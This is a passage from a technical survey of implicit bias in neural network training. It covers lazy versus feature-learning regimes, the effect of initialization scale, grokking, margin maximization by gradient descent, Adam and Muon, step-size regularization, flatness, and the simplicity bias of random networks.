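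A simpler explanation would be that gradient descent just finds the fitting weights nearest to its starting point. This gives the correct solution in the limits of large and small α, but the wrong one in between. As α shrinks, the penalty based on distance approaches the L1 norm much faster than Q_α does, so the solution depends on the path of training as well as the distance from the starting point.

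Starting the weights at unequal sizes has a large effect in the lazy regime and none in the small-scale limit. If u₁ and v₁ start at twice the size of u₂ and v₂, the lazy limit minimizes w₁²/4 + w₂², and the learned weights change from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5). As α goes to zero, the learned weights still approach (0, 1). Woodworth and colleagues found the same pattern in a ReLU network with a single input and 10,000 hidden neurons. When the initial weights were large, the network learned smooth curves resembling cubic splines, and their shape depended on the relative sizes of the two layers' initial weights. When they were small, it joined the training points with straight lines regardless of those relative sizes.

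### Depth and width

Replacing u² − v² with u^D − v^D gives a deeper version of the model. For the squared error, Woodworth and colleagues proved that every depth has the same two limits, L2 for large initializations and L1 for small ones. Depth changes how quickly the model approaches the L1 limit as α shrinks. For D ≥ 3, α needs to be only polynomially small, so a deep model can recover a sparse solution from an initialization that would be too large for a shallow one.

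In theory, the maximum-margin results for classification hold for every starting point from which the loss becomes small, but they describe unlimited training. Vardi reports an analysis of diagonal networks in which training stops at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the initial weights are large relative to that accuracy, training favors a small L2 norm instead of the sparser solutions expected from unlimited training. The starting scale can therefore matter in practice for classification too.

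The effect of width on the training regime depends on how the network's output is scaled. For a two-layer network with m hidden neurons, Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying the sum over neurons by 1/√m leads to lazy training as m grows, while multiplying it by 1/m lets the neurons keep moving. With 100-dimensional inputs, test error rose with width under the 1/√m scaling and stayed near zero under the 1/m scaling.

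A wide network can be lazy even when its output starts out small. Woodworth and colleagues studied products UVᵀ in which U and V have k columns and random entries of typical size α. The entries of the product have typical size α²√k because positive and negative terms partly cancel, but the regime depends on α²k, which is √k times larger. They tested this on a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one with 60 entries revealed. When α²k was well below 1, training filled in the matrix with a nuclear norm close to the true matrix's. When α²k was well above 1, the unseen entries stayed near their random initial values, as they do when gradient descent trains the entries directly.

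### Scaling each layer separately

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this analysis to deeper networks by letting the initial weights, multipliers and learning rate of each layer depend on the width n. They proved that whenever these choices keep training from diverging or stalling, in the infinite-width limit either the features change or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

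The default scaling in common software gives the kernel regime. Its learning rate must shrink like 1/n as the width n grows to keep training stable, so the hidden features do not change during training in the infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal-update parameterization, which starts the output weights at size 1/n instead of 1/√n. The smaller output weights allow larger steps in the earlier layers while keeping training stable. When applied directly to the weights, the learning rates are proportional to n in the first layer, constant in the middle layers and proportional to 1/n in the last. Every layer's features can then change by an amount that does not vanish as the network widens.

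Yang and Hu computed the resulting limits for Word2Vec, which learns vectors for words from text, and for learning to recognize handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the feature-learning limit outperformed the kernel limit and finite-width networks, and wider networks came closer to its performance. In the kernel limit, the word vectors stayed essentially random. Yang and Hu note that their theorem does not rule out feature learning in finite-width networks, which include ordinary networks with default settings.

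### Imbalance between layers

Two initializations can compute the same function with the same overall scale and still lead to different regimes. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós et al., 2024) analyzes this in the model f(x) = a(w·x), which has one hidden neuron and no activation function. Its overall weight vector is β = aw, so doubling a and halving w leaves the function unchanged.

If g is the slope of the error with respect to β, gradient flow with learning rates η_a and η_w gives da/dt = −η_a(w·g) and dw/dt = −η_w·a·g. It follows that the quantity

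δ = η_w a² − η_a‖w‖²

never changes during training, because both terms change at the same rate. Meanwhile β moves at the rate −(η_w a² g + η_a(w·g)w). The first term is ordinary gradient descent on β, and the second only lengthens or shortens β in the direction it already has.

- When δ is large and positive, a is large and w learns much faster than a. The first term dominates, so β follows ordinary gradient descent and training is lazy.
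- When δ is zero, both terms matter and the kernel changes during training.
- When δ is large and negative, β keeps its initial direction and changes only in length. If it can fit the data that way, training ends there. Otherwise a slow rotation follows, with feature learning delayed until after the first, lazy phase.

With x = (1, 2) and y = 2, training from a start close to zero ends at (0.4, 0.8) whether δ is positive or zero, as long as β does not pass through zero. One of these runs is lazy and the other is not, but they learn the same function. If δ is very negative and w initially points along (1, 1), training ends near (0.67, 0.67) instead. A change of regime therefore need not change the learned function. The learned function can also change within the lazy regime, since large negative and large positive values of δ can both give lazy training on this example.

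In ReLU networks, however, the kernel can change a great deal while the weights travel only a short distance. This happens when the early layer learns faster and the overall scale is small, because neurons can then rotate quickly and switch on for different inputs. Kunin and colleagues obtained their lowest test loss from this kind of initialization in an experiment with 100-dimensional inputs and labels from a small "teacher" network. Small weight movement is therefore an unreliable sign of lazy training in nonlinear networks, and it is better to measure the kernel directly.

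### Lazy and ordinary training compared

Chizat and colleagues tested the practical value of feature learning on CIFAR-10. They subtracted the initial output of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, from its current output and multiplied the difference by constants from 1 to 10 million. Test accuracy fell as the multiplier grew and then levelled off, as expected once the network was effectively linear. They then widened VGG-11 and a ResNet to give the lazy versions a better chance of performing well.

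| Method on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Linear method on random features | not given | 84.2% |

The training column shows that the lazy networks did not fit the data, which weakens the comparison as evidence about inductive bias, because they never reached any interpolating solution. Chizat and colleagues traced this to a badly conditioned kernel, whose small eigenvalues make some components extremely slow to learn. They also cite a linearized convolutional network, designed to avoid that problem, which reached 77.4% without data augmentation. Slow optimization could therefore account for a large part of the gap between 61.7% and 89.7%.

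The 77.4% is well above the 52.39% that Zhang and colleagues' fully connected network reached with ordinary training on the same images. The experiments differ in other respects, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit of a convolutional design comes from the features it has at initialization.

Woodworth and colleagues ran a cleaner test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons, starting from different multiples of a standard initialization and tuning the learning rate separately for each. Every network fitted all 60,000 training images. Test error was about 1.4% when the initial weights were at most twice the standard size and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times that size. Training only the output layer, with the hidden layer left random, gave 2.7%. Feature learning removed roughly two-fifths of the errors,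 but the task is easy, and even the lazy network classified more than 97% of the digits correctly. Standard initializations lay just outside the lazy regime, which they regard as a good compromise between generalization and training speed.

### Grokking as a change of regime

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data until much later, when its test performance jumps. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network first fits the data with the features it has at initialization and only later learns better ones.

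Their main example is a two-layer network that learns y = ½(b·x)², where b is a hidden direction in D dimensions. The activation function is h + (ε/2)h², so ε controls how well the initial network can represent a quadratic function. The initial kernel has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. A lazy network therefore needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn the target, while a network that aligns its weights with b can learn it from a number proportional to D. Between those two sample sizes, a network that starts out lazy can reach a low training loss with a solution that generalizes poorly, then generalize better as its weights align with b.

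Kumar and colleagues found that larger multipliers on the network's output lengthened the delay and small ones removed it. In the limit of an infinite multiplier, the network stayed with the poor kernel solution. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the norm of the weights rose during training, which counts against explanations in which grokking requires the norm to shrink. They attribute the known link between grokking and large initial weights to large weights making a network lazy. Adjusting the output multiplier also eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, a task used in earlier work on the subject.

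On this account, grokking should occur only if the initial kernel suits the task badly, training starts lazy, and the training set is large enough to allow generalization but small enough that training loss and test loss can separate. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) concludes that grokking is a special case of poor initialization, which can be fixed by reducing the size of the initial weights relative to the labels. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) adopts the lazy-to-rich description but calls the causal role of the weight norm unclear, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training with adaptive optimizers is less well understood.

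A single run passes through both kinds of solution, with the same architecture, optimizer and starting point before and after the jump. An experiment on where the bias comes from can therefore record either solution, depending on how long training lasts.

### Two rules from the same transformer

Initialization can also determine which rule a network extends to a new case. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) describes experiments in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives a number x and a pair of symbols. Each symbol stands for an operation, and the correct output usually comes from applying both to x. The pair (3, 4) is an exception, for which the training data give x − 6. Training never includes the reversed pair, (4, 3). A network that combined the two operations would output x − 10 for it, while one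 that treated it like (3, 4) would output x − 6.

Small initial weights led to the composed answer, x − 10, while large ones led to the symmetric answer, x − 6, with close to 100% consistency in some settings. Large initial weights in deep models also caused errors on pairs that had appeared in training. GPT-2, an early language model, showed a similar trend. Scale had a strong effect on this nonlinear task, but the task was designed so that two rules fit the training data. The results do not establish how often ordinary training data fit more than one rule.

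### When the lazy solution is the better one

Neither regime is better for every target. If the true weights in the two-input example are (0.4, 0.8), training with a large α recovers them almost exactly, while training with α = 0.01 gives a prediction of 0.01 instead of 0.4 for the input (1, 0). A small α is better if the true weights are (0, 1). In problems with d inputs of which only r matter, the number of examples needed is proportional to r log d for the smallest-L1 solution and to d for the smallest-L2 solution.

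How well a kernel performs also depends on the task. Kumar and colleagues note that linearized networks can do well when the target lies in the leading components of the initial kernel, because there is then little need to learn new features. With enough data, a lazy network can also learn targets that are less aligned with its kernel. Lazy training also avoids the slow escape from the saddle point at zero and has convergence guarantees that are hard to obtain outside the lazy regime.

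### Whether scale belongs to the architecture or the optimizer

The two-weight model starts at w = 0 for every α, so changing α affects the result only once gradient descent begins. Maximal-update scaling is a similar case in deep networks. In Yang and Hu's networks, dividing the output weights by √n divides every output by the same constant, so random networks assign the same yes-or-no labels as before. The architecture's prior over classifications is therefore unchanged, but the network now learns features during training instead of following a fixed kernel. These two cases suggest that initialization scale should be treated as part of the training procedure.

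The lazy regime gives some support to the view that the two biases can be separated. In this regime, the depth, activation function and initial variance determine the kernel independently of the data, and gradient descent only selects the smallest change in the weights that fits the training data. Comparing a lazy convolutional network with a lazy fully connected one in effect compares two fixed kernels, which their architectures largely determine. Once features change during training, the kernel depends on the data and the optimization path, so the biases can no longer be separated this way.

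Part of the disagreement is about how to describe a change, because the same change can appear as a multiplier in the network, as larger initial weights or as smaller labels. Learning rates can also substitute for initial sizes. In the one-neuron model, dividing each layer's weights by the square root of its learning rate turns unequal rates into equal ones, with different initial sizes and a constant multiplier on the output.

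For comparisons with guess and check, it is most useful to count initialization scale as part of the optimizer, because scale does not affect guess and check on ReLU classifiers without biases. The optimizer's measured contribution then depends on the scale the experimenter chooses, as it did in Peleg and Hein's experiment with two starting distributions.

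## Proofs that the update rule selects among solutions

Changing only the update rule, while keeping the network and its parameterization fixed, can also change what the network learns. The clearest proofs are for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss, because in many of these cases the starting point and step size do not affect the final solution.

### Gradient descent and the L2 margin

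The exponential loss of a linear classifier with weights w, on an example x with label y, is exp(−y(w·x)). Once w separates the two classes it keeps growing, but only its direction affects the predictions.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest L2 margin, from any starting point and for any small enough step size. This happens because the gradient is a sum of the training inputs weighted by their losses. If two positive examples have outputs of 10 and 12, the second has e⁻², or about 14%, as much influence on the next step as the first. Once w has doubled in length, the outputs are 20 and 24, and the second example has less than 2% as much influence as the first. Eventually only the examples closest to the decision boundary, the support vectors, still affect the direction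 of w, which becomes a sum of positive multiples of them. For a linear classifier, any separating direction of that form has the largest L2 margin.

Mini-batch noise does not change this limit. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves that SGD with a fixed learning rate converges to the same direction for almost every separable dataset.

### A different norm gives a different margin

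Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method takes the step that lowers the loss most for its length, and the methods differ in the norm used to measure length. The L2 norm gives gradient descent. The L∞ norm (the largest absolute value of any entry) gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. The L1 norm gives coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the steepest slope.

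Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that steepest descent in any norm maximizes the margin in that norm. For infinitely small steps, the argument is short. Let E be the total exponential loss and γ the largest possible margin, reached by a direction u of length 1. Moving along u lowers E at a rate of at least γE, and steepest descent lowers it at least as fast. After w has traveled a distance s, the loss is at most E₀exp(−γs), so every example's output has the right sign and a size of at least γs − log E₀. The norm of w has grown by at most s, which gives

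margin ≥ (γs − log E₀) / (‖w₀‖ + s)

As s grows, the right-hand side approaches γ, and the initial loss and weights no longer matter.

For a single positive example x = (1, 2), the three methods give three different classifiers.

| Update rule | Final direction | L1 margin | L2 margin | L∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
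| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

Each rule has the largest margin in its own norm. All three classify the training example correctly, but they disagree on new inputs such as (3, −2), where gradient descent predicts the negative class and sign descent predicts the positive one.

This result depends on the loss. With squared error, training ends at finite weights, so the effect of early steps does not fade. In a small example with the L4/3 norm, Gunasekar and colleagues found that the solution depended on the step size, and that even infinitely small steps did not lead to the solution with the smallest L4/3 norm among those that fit the data.

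Even under the exponential loss, the final direction of an adaptive method's weights can depend on the starting point and step size. AdaGrad, for example, divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite, because the gradients shrink quickly. Early gradients therefore have a lasting effect on how fast each weight moves relative to the others.

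### Homogeneous networks

In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) extended the L2 result to homogeneous networks, with the first-order guarantee described earlier. They tracked the margin during training by dividing the smallest correct output on the training set by the L-th power of the L2 norm of all the weights, where L is the number of layers. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the analysis to steepest descent in other norms.

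A solution can satisfy the first-order conditions without having the largest margin. In a linear network with w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, trained again on the single example (1, 2), a₂ and b₂ never move if they start at exactly zero, because their gradients are also zero. Training then ends along (1, 0), which satisfies the first-order conditions but has half the weight-space margin of the best direction, (0, 1). Any positive starting values, however small, would let a₂ and b₂ grow, so this stationary point is unstable, but the theorem alone does not rule it out.

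### How Adam and Muon work

Most large networks train with more elaborate rules than gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. Common defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The stability constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient changes slowly, m̂ is close to g and √v̂ is close to |g|, so the weight moves by about η in the direction that lowers the loss. Two weights with gradients of 1 and 0.001 then move about equally far, as they would under sign descent.

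Muon works on whole weight matrices. It averages the gradients of a matrix and sets all the nonzero singular values of that average to 1 before taking a step, though practical versions do this approximately. If the average has singular values of 10 and 0.1, the step is equally large along both corresponding directions. Apart from the averaging, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. For a matrix with one row, the spectral norm equals the L2 norm, so on the example (1, 2) Muon would point along (1, 2), as gradient descent does.

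Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam without its stability constant favors a large L∞ margin, while Muon favors a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. Engineers often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. The combination favors a large margin in a hybrid norm:

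max{(η_A/η_M) × largest spectral norm, largest absolute value of the other weights}

Here η_A and η_M are the base learning rates of Adam and Muon. If Muon's rate is ten times Adam's, the spectral norms count for one-tenth as much, so the matrices can grow ten times larger without contributing more.

These are again first-order results. They assume a smooth activation function, a learning rate that decays fast enough, and weights whose direction converges. To test the results, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest L∞ margins. ReLU networks behaved similarly, although the proof covers them only under an extra condition that those runs appeared to violate. The theory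 predicts which margin each optimizer increases. Whether a larger margin of a given type improves accuracy on new data depends on the task, and Gronich and Vardi leave open when choosing an optimizer deliberately would help.

### The stability constant and the learning-rate schedule

Earlier proofs that kept the stability constant ε in Adam's denominator found an L2 bias, because gradients eventually become much smaller than ε. The denominator is then nearly constant, and Adam turns into gradient descent with step size η/ε.

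Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long Adam takes to move a linear classifier from the L∞ solution towards the L2 solution when the learning rate decays as 1/t^a. For a between 1/3 and 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε) raised to the power 1/(1 − a), when the classifier still has nearly the largest L∞ margin. Moving it noticeably towards the L2 solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. When a = 1, the first number of steps grows as a power of 1/ε and the second grows exponentially.

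For the example (1, 2), with ε = 10⁻⁸ and the exponential loss, a rough calculation shows that Adam follows (1, 1) until the loss is about 10⁻⁸ and both weights are about 6. Turning the direction from (1, 1) to (1, 1.5) then requires the learning rates of all later steps to add up to about 4 × 10¹², which would take 4 × 10¹⁵ steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001. The L2 limit is correct, but no one would train this classifier long enough to see it. On other data the later change may begin to matter sooner, and Fan and Szepesvári note that it can improve or worsen accuracy after the classifier has fitted its training data, which connects it to grokking.

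*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) showed that the L∞ result depends on the learning-rate schedule, even with ε = 0. In a homogeneous network of depth 4, Adam has the L∞ bias if the learning rate decays faster than t^(−0.75). If the rate decays more slowly than t^(−0.25) or is constant, Adam has no such fixed bias. Between those rates, the L∞ result holds if the gradient's direction converges to a limit with no zero entries.

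The change occurs because Adam's average v shrinks slowly, by at most 0.1% per step at the default β₂ of 0.999. In a deep network trained with a constant learning rate, the gradients shrink so quickly that old ones continue to dominate v. The ratios between the entries of v then settle at values that depend on the path of training, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed multiplier for each weight. It favors a weighted L2 margin, but the weighting differs from run to run. For linear networks with one neuron per layer, Gronich and Vardi proved that changing only the starting point can move the final direction continuously over a range on the same two training examples. For wider deep linear networks, they proved that no nonconstant convex function of the weights describes what Adam always favors.

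These theorems do not contradict one another, because they assume different constants and schedules, but together they make it unsafe to attribute a single margin bias to Adam. The result also depends on whether weight decay is added, as it commonly is. Gronich and Vardi cite a proof that, with weight decay, Adam approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the largest weight.

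### How much training the margin results need

Linear classifiers converge to the maximum-margin direction at the 1/log t rate mentioned earlier, so halving the distance to it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, at a rate of about 1/t.

Soudry and colleagues looked for signs of this slow improvement in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

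| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Validation error continued to fall after the network had nearly fitted the training data, consistent with the theory. Validation loss rose at the same time because larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. But the error fell by 3.3 percentage points between epochs 50 and 400, and by only 0.2 points over the last 3,600 epochs. In this run, at least, late margin growth accounts for very little of the network's accuracy.

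Lyu and Li found that the normalized margin grew similarly slowly in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than ordinary training reaches. If the optimizer contributes much to generalization, most of that contribution probably comes earlier in training.

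### Finite steps

Step size can affect the solution well before the margin results apply. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent with step size η closely follows gradient flow on a modified loss:

E + (η/4)|∇E|²

The extra term arises because the gradient changes during a step. Over a time η, gradient flow on E moves the weights by approximately −η∇E + (η²/2)H∇E, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient descent uses the initial gradient for the whole step and moves them by −η∇E. To match gradient descent, the flow needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)H∇E, which is the negative gradient of (η/4)|∇E|². This penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not favor any of the solutions that fit the data, but it changes the path and so can change which solution training reaches.

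The two-factor model ab with loss ½(ab − 1)² shows the effect. As in the one-neuron model, gradient flow preserves the imbalance a² − b². A gradient descent step multiplies it by exactly 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the error. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0 gives the following results.

| Step size η | Final (a, b) | Curvature, a² + b² | Largest stable curvature, 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 | no limit |
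| 0.2 | (2.02, 0.50) | 4.32 | 10.00 |
| 0.4 | (1.83, 0.55) | 3.65 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | (1.03, 0.97) | 2.00 | 3.33 |

Curvature here means the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures how sharply the loss rises around a solution. Larger steps lead to flatter solutions, as Barrett and Dherin also found with this model. But all four solutions compute the same function, so in this case the optimizer selects different weights without changing any prediction.

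In image classifiers, Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates coincided with smaller gradient penalties and higher test accuracy. Because the learning rate affects more than this penalty, they also added the penalty to the loss explicitly. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which is better evidence that the penalty itself can help. Their analysis assumes a moderate learning rate, and the penalty does not help gradient descent escape a local minimum.

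The last column of the table comes from a separate stability condition. Near a solution with curvature λ along the sharpest direction, each step multiplies the distance to the solution in that direction by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, that distance grows and gradient descent cannot settle there. At η = 0.6, this rules out the solution that infinitely small steps reach. When neural networks train on the full dataset at every step, the curvature often rises to about 2/η and stays near that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. The modified loss describes this regime poorly because it includes only the first correction for step size, and the later corrections are no longer small.

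### Noise from mini-batches and labels

*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains that for SGD, the penalty applies to the gradient of each mini-batch. It therefore pushes SGD away from points where large mini-batch gradients cancel out over the full dataset, an effect that full-batch gradient descent lacks. But at a solution that fits every example exactly under the squared error, all the mini-batch gradients are zero, so the penalty has no effect.

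Label noise, a fresh random error added to the two-factor model's target at every step, keeps the error r from settling at zero, so the factor 1 − η²r² continues to reduce the imbalance. With η = 0.1 and errors of about 0.5, the imbalance halves roughly every 280 steps. The weights drift along the set of good fits until a and b are nearly equal, where the curvature is lowest. This calculation is specific to two factors, but it shows how noise can favor flat solutions even when the average gradient does not distinguish among the good fits. A different account treats SGD's noise as a way of sampling from a posterior.

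### Can flatness explain generalization?

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that flatness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the loss's curvature but not the function. In the two-factor model, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give ab = 1, but their curvatures are 2 and about 100. The two settings make identical predictions, so they generalize equally well. The flatness of a weight setting therefore cannot by itself explain why its function generalizes.

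One reply is that gradient descent also depends on scaling. Its stability limit applies to the actual weights, so flatness can still help to predict where training ends. A stronger reply is to compare the flattest version of each function, which removes the freedom to rescale. With w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, and the single example x = (1, 2) with target 2, the lowest curvature for a function that fits the example is 2(|w₁| + 4|w₂|). This is 4 for (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0), 7.2 for (0.4, 0.8) and 8 for (0, 1). A preference for flatness would therefore favor (2, 0), but gradient flow from tiny, equal starting values leads to (0, 1). If the model stores w₁ and w₂ directly, every fitting solution has a curvature of 5, so flatness does not distinguish between them.

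Flatness can thus distinguish between functions, but which function it favors depends on the parameterization, and that function may not be the right one. Evidence that flat solutions generalize well also does not show that the optimizer is responsible for the generalization. The band of weights that fit the data within a small tolerance is widest where the output changes least with the weights. In the two-factor model, it is about seven times wider at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1). Drawing weights uniformly at random and keeping those that nearly fit would therefore also favor flat solutions, without any gradient steps.

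## Random untrained networks and the architecture's prior

With enough random draws of the weights, researchers can estimate the prior P(f) directly, at least for the most common functions.

### Counting functions in a small network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, used a fully connected ReLU network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. The team checked that the network could compute almost all of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew weights from several Gaussian and uniform distributions, 10 billion times for one distribution and 10 million times for each of the others, and counted how often each function appeared.

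If all the functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. In fact some functions appeared again and again, and the choice of distribution made little difference. The function at rank r in order of frequency had a probability close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(88.7r)

This formula has no adjustable constants. It implies that the most common function appears in about 1.1% of draws and that probabilities vary over about 39 orders of magnitude. The draws cover at most ten of those orders of magnitude, and the rest of the range is extrapolated.

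The ideal measure of a function's complexity would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints its string, but no algorithm can compute this in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which splits a string into pieces that have not appeared earlier in it. They multiplied the number of pieces by log₂ 128 = 7 and averaged the results of reading the string forwards and backwards. A constant function scores 7 by definition. The alternating string 1010… splits into three pieces (1, 0 and one long repetition) and scores 21. In a sample of 100 million draws, all the high-probability functions had low complexity.

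Lempel-Ziv complexity is a crude substitute. It depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, and it is high for the digits of π even though a short program can print them. Valle Pérez and colleagues replied that they found the same pattern when they used the size of the smallest Boolean expression for each function, and when they used two measures of how often small changes to the input change the output. They left open which measure best captures the regularities in real data.

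The preference for simple functions is not only a preference for nearly constant ones. About 550 million functions give the same answer on at least 123 of the 128 inputs. Even if these were the 550 million most common functions, the formula above would give them only 23% of the total probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this further by training a smaller network on target functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones. Test error still rose with the complexity of the target.

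In larger networks, a function's probability can't be estimated by counting how often it recurs, because almost every random draw gives a new function. For a four-layer convolutional network that labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the team instead estimated probabilities from a formula for infinitely wide networks. Among 250 random draws, simpler labelings were again more probable.

### Why probable functions must be simple

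Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) developed the theory behind these results in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They start from the idea that a probable output of a simple procedure must have a short description.

Suppose a short program can list every weight setting, at some finite precision, and work out the function that each one gives. It can then calculate P(f) for every function and assign shorter codewords to more probable functions, so that f gets a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A function with probability 1/1,000 gets about 10 bits. The program and the codeword together are enough to reconstruct f, so its Kolmogorov complexity K(f) can be at most

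K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c

where c is the length of the program, which is the same for every f. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). In practice researchers replace K with a computable approximation K̃ and use

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

with constants a and b that depend on the network but not on the function. Every additional 1/a units of complexity halve the highest probability that a function can have.

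The argument is useful only if the program is much shorter than a typical output. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that a description of the network grows slowly with the number of input bits n, while a typical function needs 2^n bits. At n = 7 that is only 128 bits, and a program that evaluates a neural network could easily be longer, so the evidence for the bound in their small network is mostly empirical. They list other conditions, including that many weight settings give the same function and that the network's outputs are not mostly pseudorandom. They consider this last condition the least understood.

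A network that gave every function the same probability, 2^−128, would also satisfy the bound, so the bound does not prove that a network is biased. It also does not imply that every simple function is common. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, many outputs have probabilities far below the bound for their complexity. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that such outputs come from unusually simple inputs, which here would mean unusually regular weight settings. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs can have only a limited share of the total probability.

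### How components change the prior

The same bound describes how RNA sequences fold and how a formula prices financial options, so it cannot explain why some networks are more biased than others. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared architectures directly. They evaluated random networks with two input variables on a 64 × 64 grid and treated the outputs as a grayscale image. They measured the image's complexity by its average Fourier frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

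| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU activations | Low, but rises slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Residual (skip) connections | Close to the lowest level for every activation |
| Layer normalization | No longer depends on weight size |
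| Gating, in which signals multiply each other | Higher, even with ReLU |
| Width | No effect |

Larger weights only rescale the output of a ReLU layer. Tanh levels off for large inputs, so large weights turn each neuron into an approximate step function, and several layers of steps can produce a rapidly varying function. Residual connections keep complexity low because they let signals bypass the nonlinear layers.

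Simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular designs. To show that a network can lack it, Teney and colleagues built one whose adjustable weights are the strengths and phases of sine waves. With random weights, every frequency is equally strong and the output looks like white noise. After training on part of an image, this network reproduced the training pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the other pixels were essentially random, so gradient descent did not compensate for the missing bias.

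They also tested an untrained GPT-2. For each setting, they generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, using new random weights for each sequence and always choosing the highest-scoring next token. The standard design produced fairly repetitive sequences. Replacing its GELU activations with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing them with tanh or sine made them more complex. This way of choosing tokens may itself encourage repetition, but it was the same for every activation, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

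### The ordered and chaotic regimes

Most of these comparisons change the architecture. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture fixed and changed its prior by varying σ_w, the spread of the random weights. They used tanh networks with 10 hidden layers of 40 neurons and the same 7-bit inputs as before. When σ_w is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. A large σ_w puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow, so similar inputs often receive different labels and random networks compute more complex functions.

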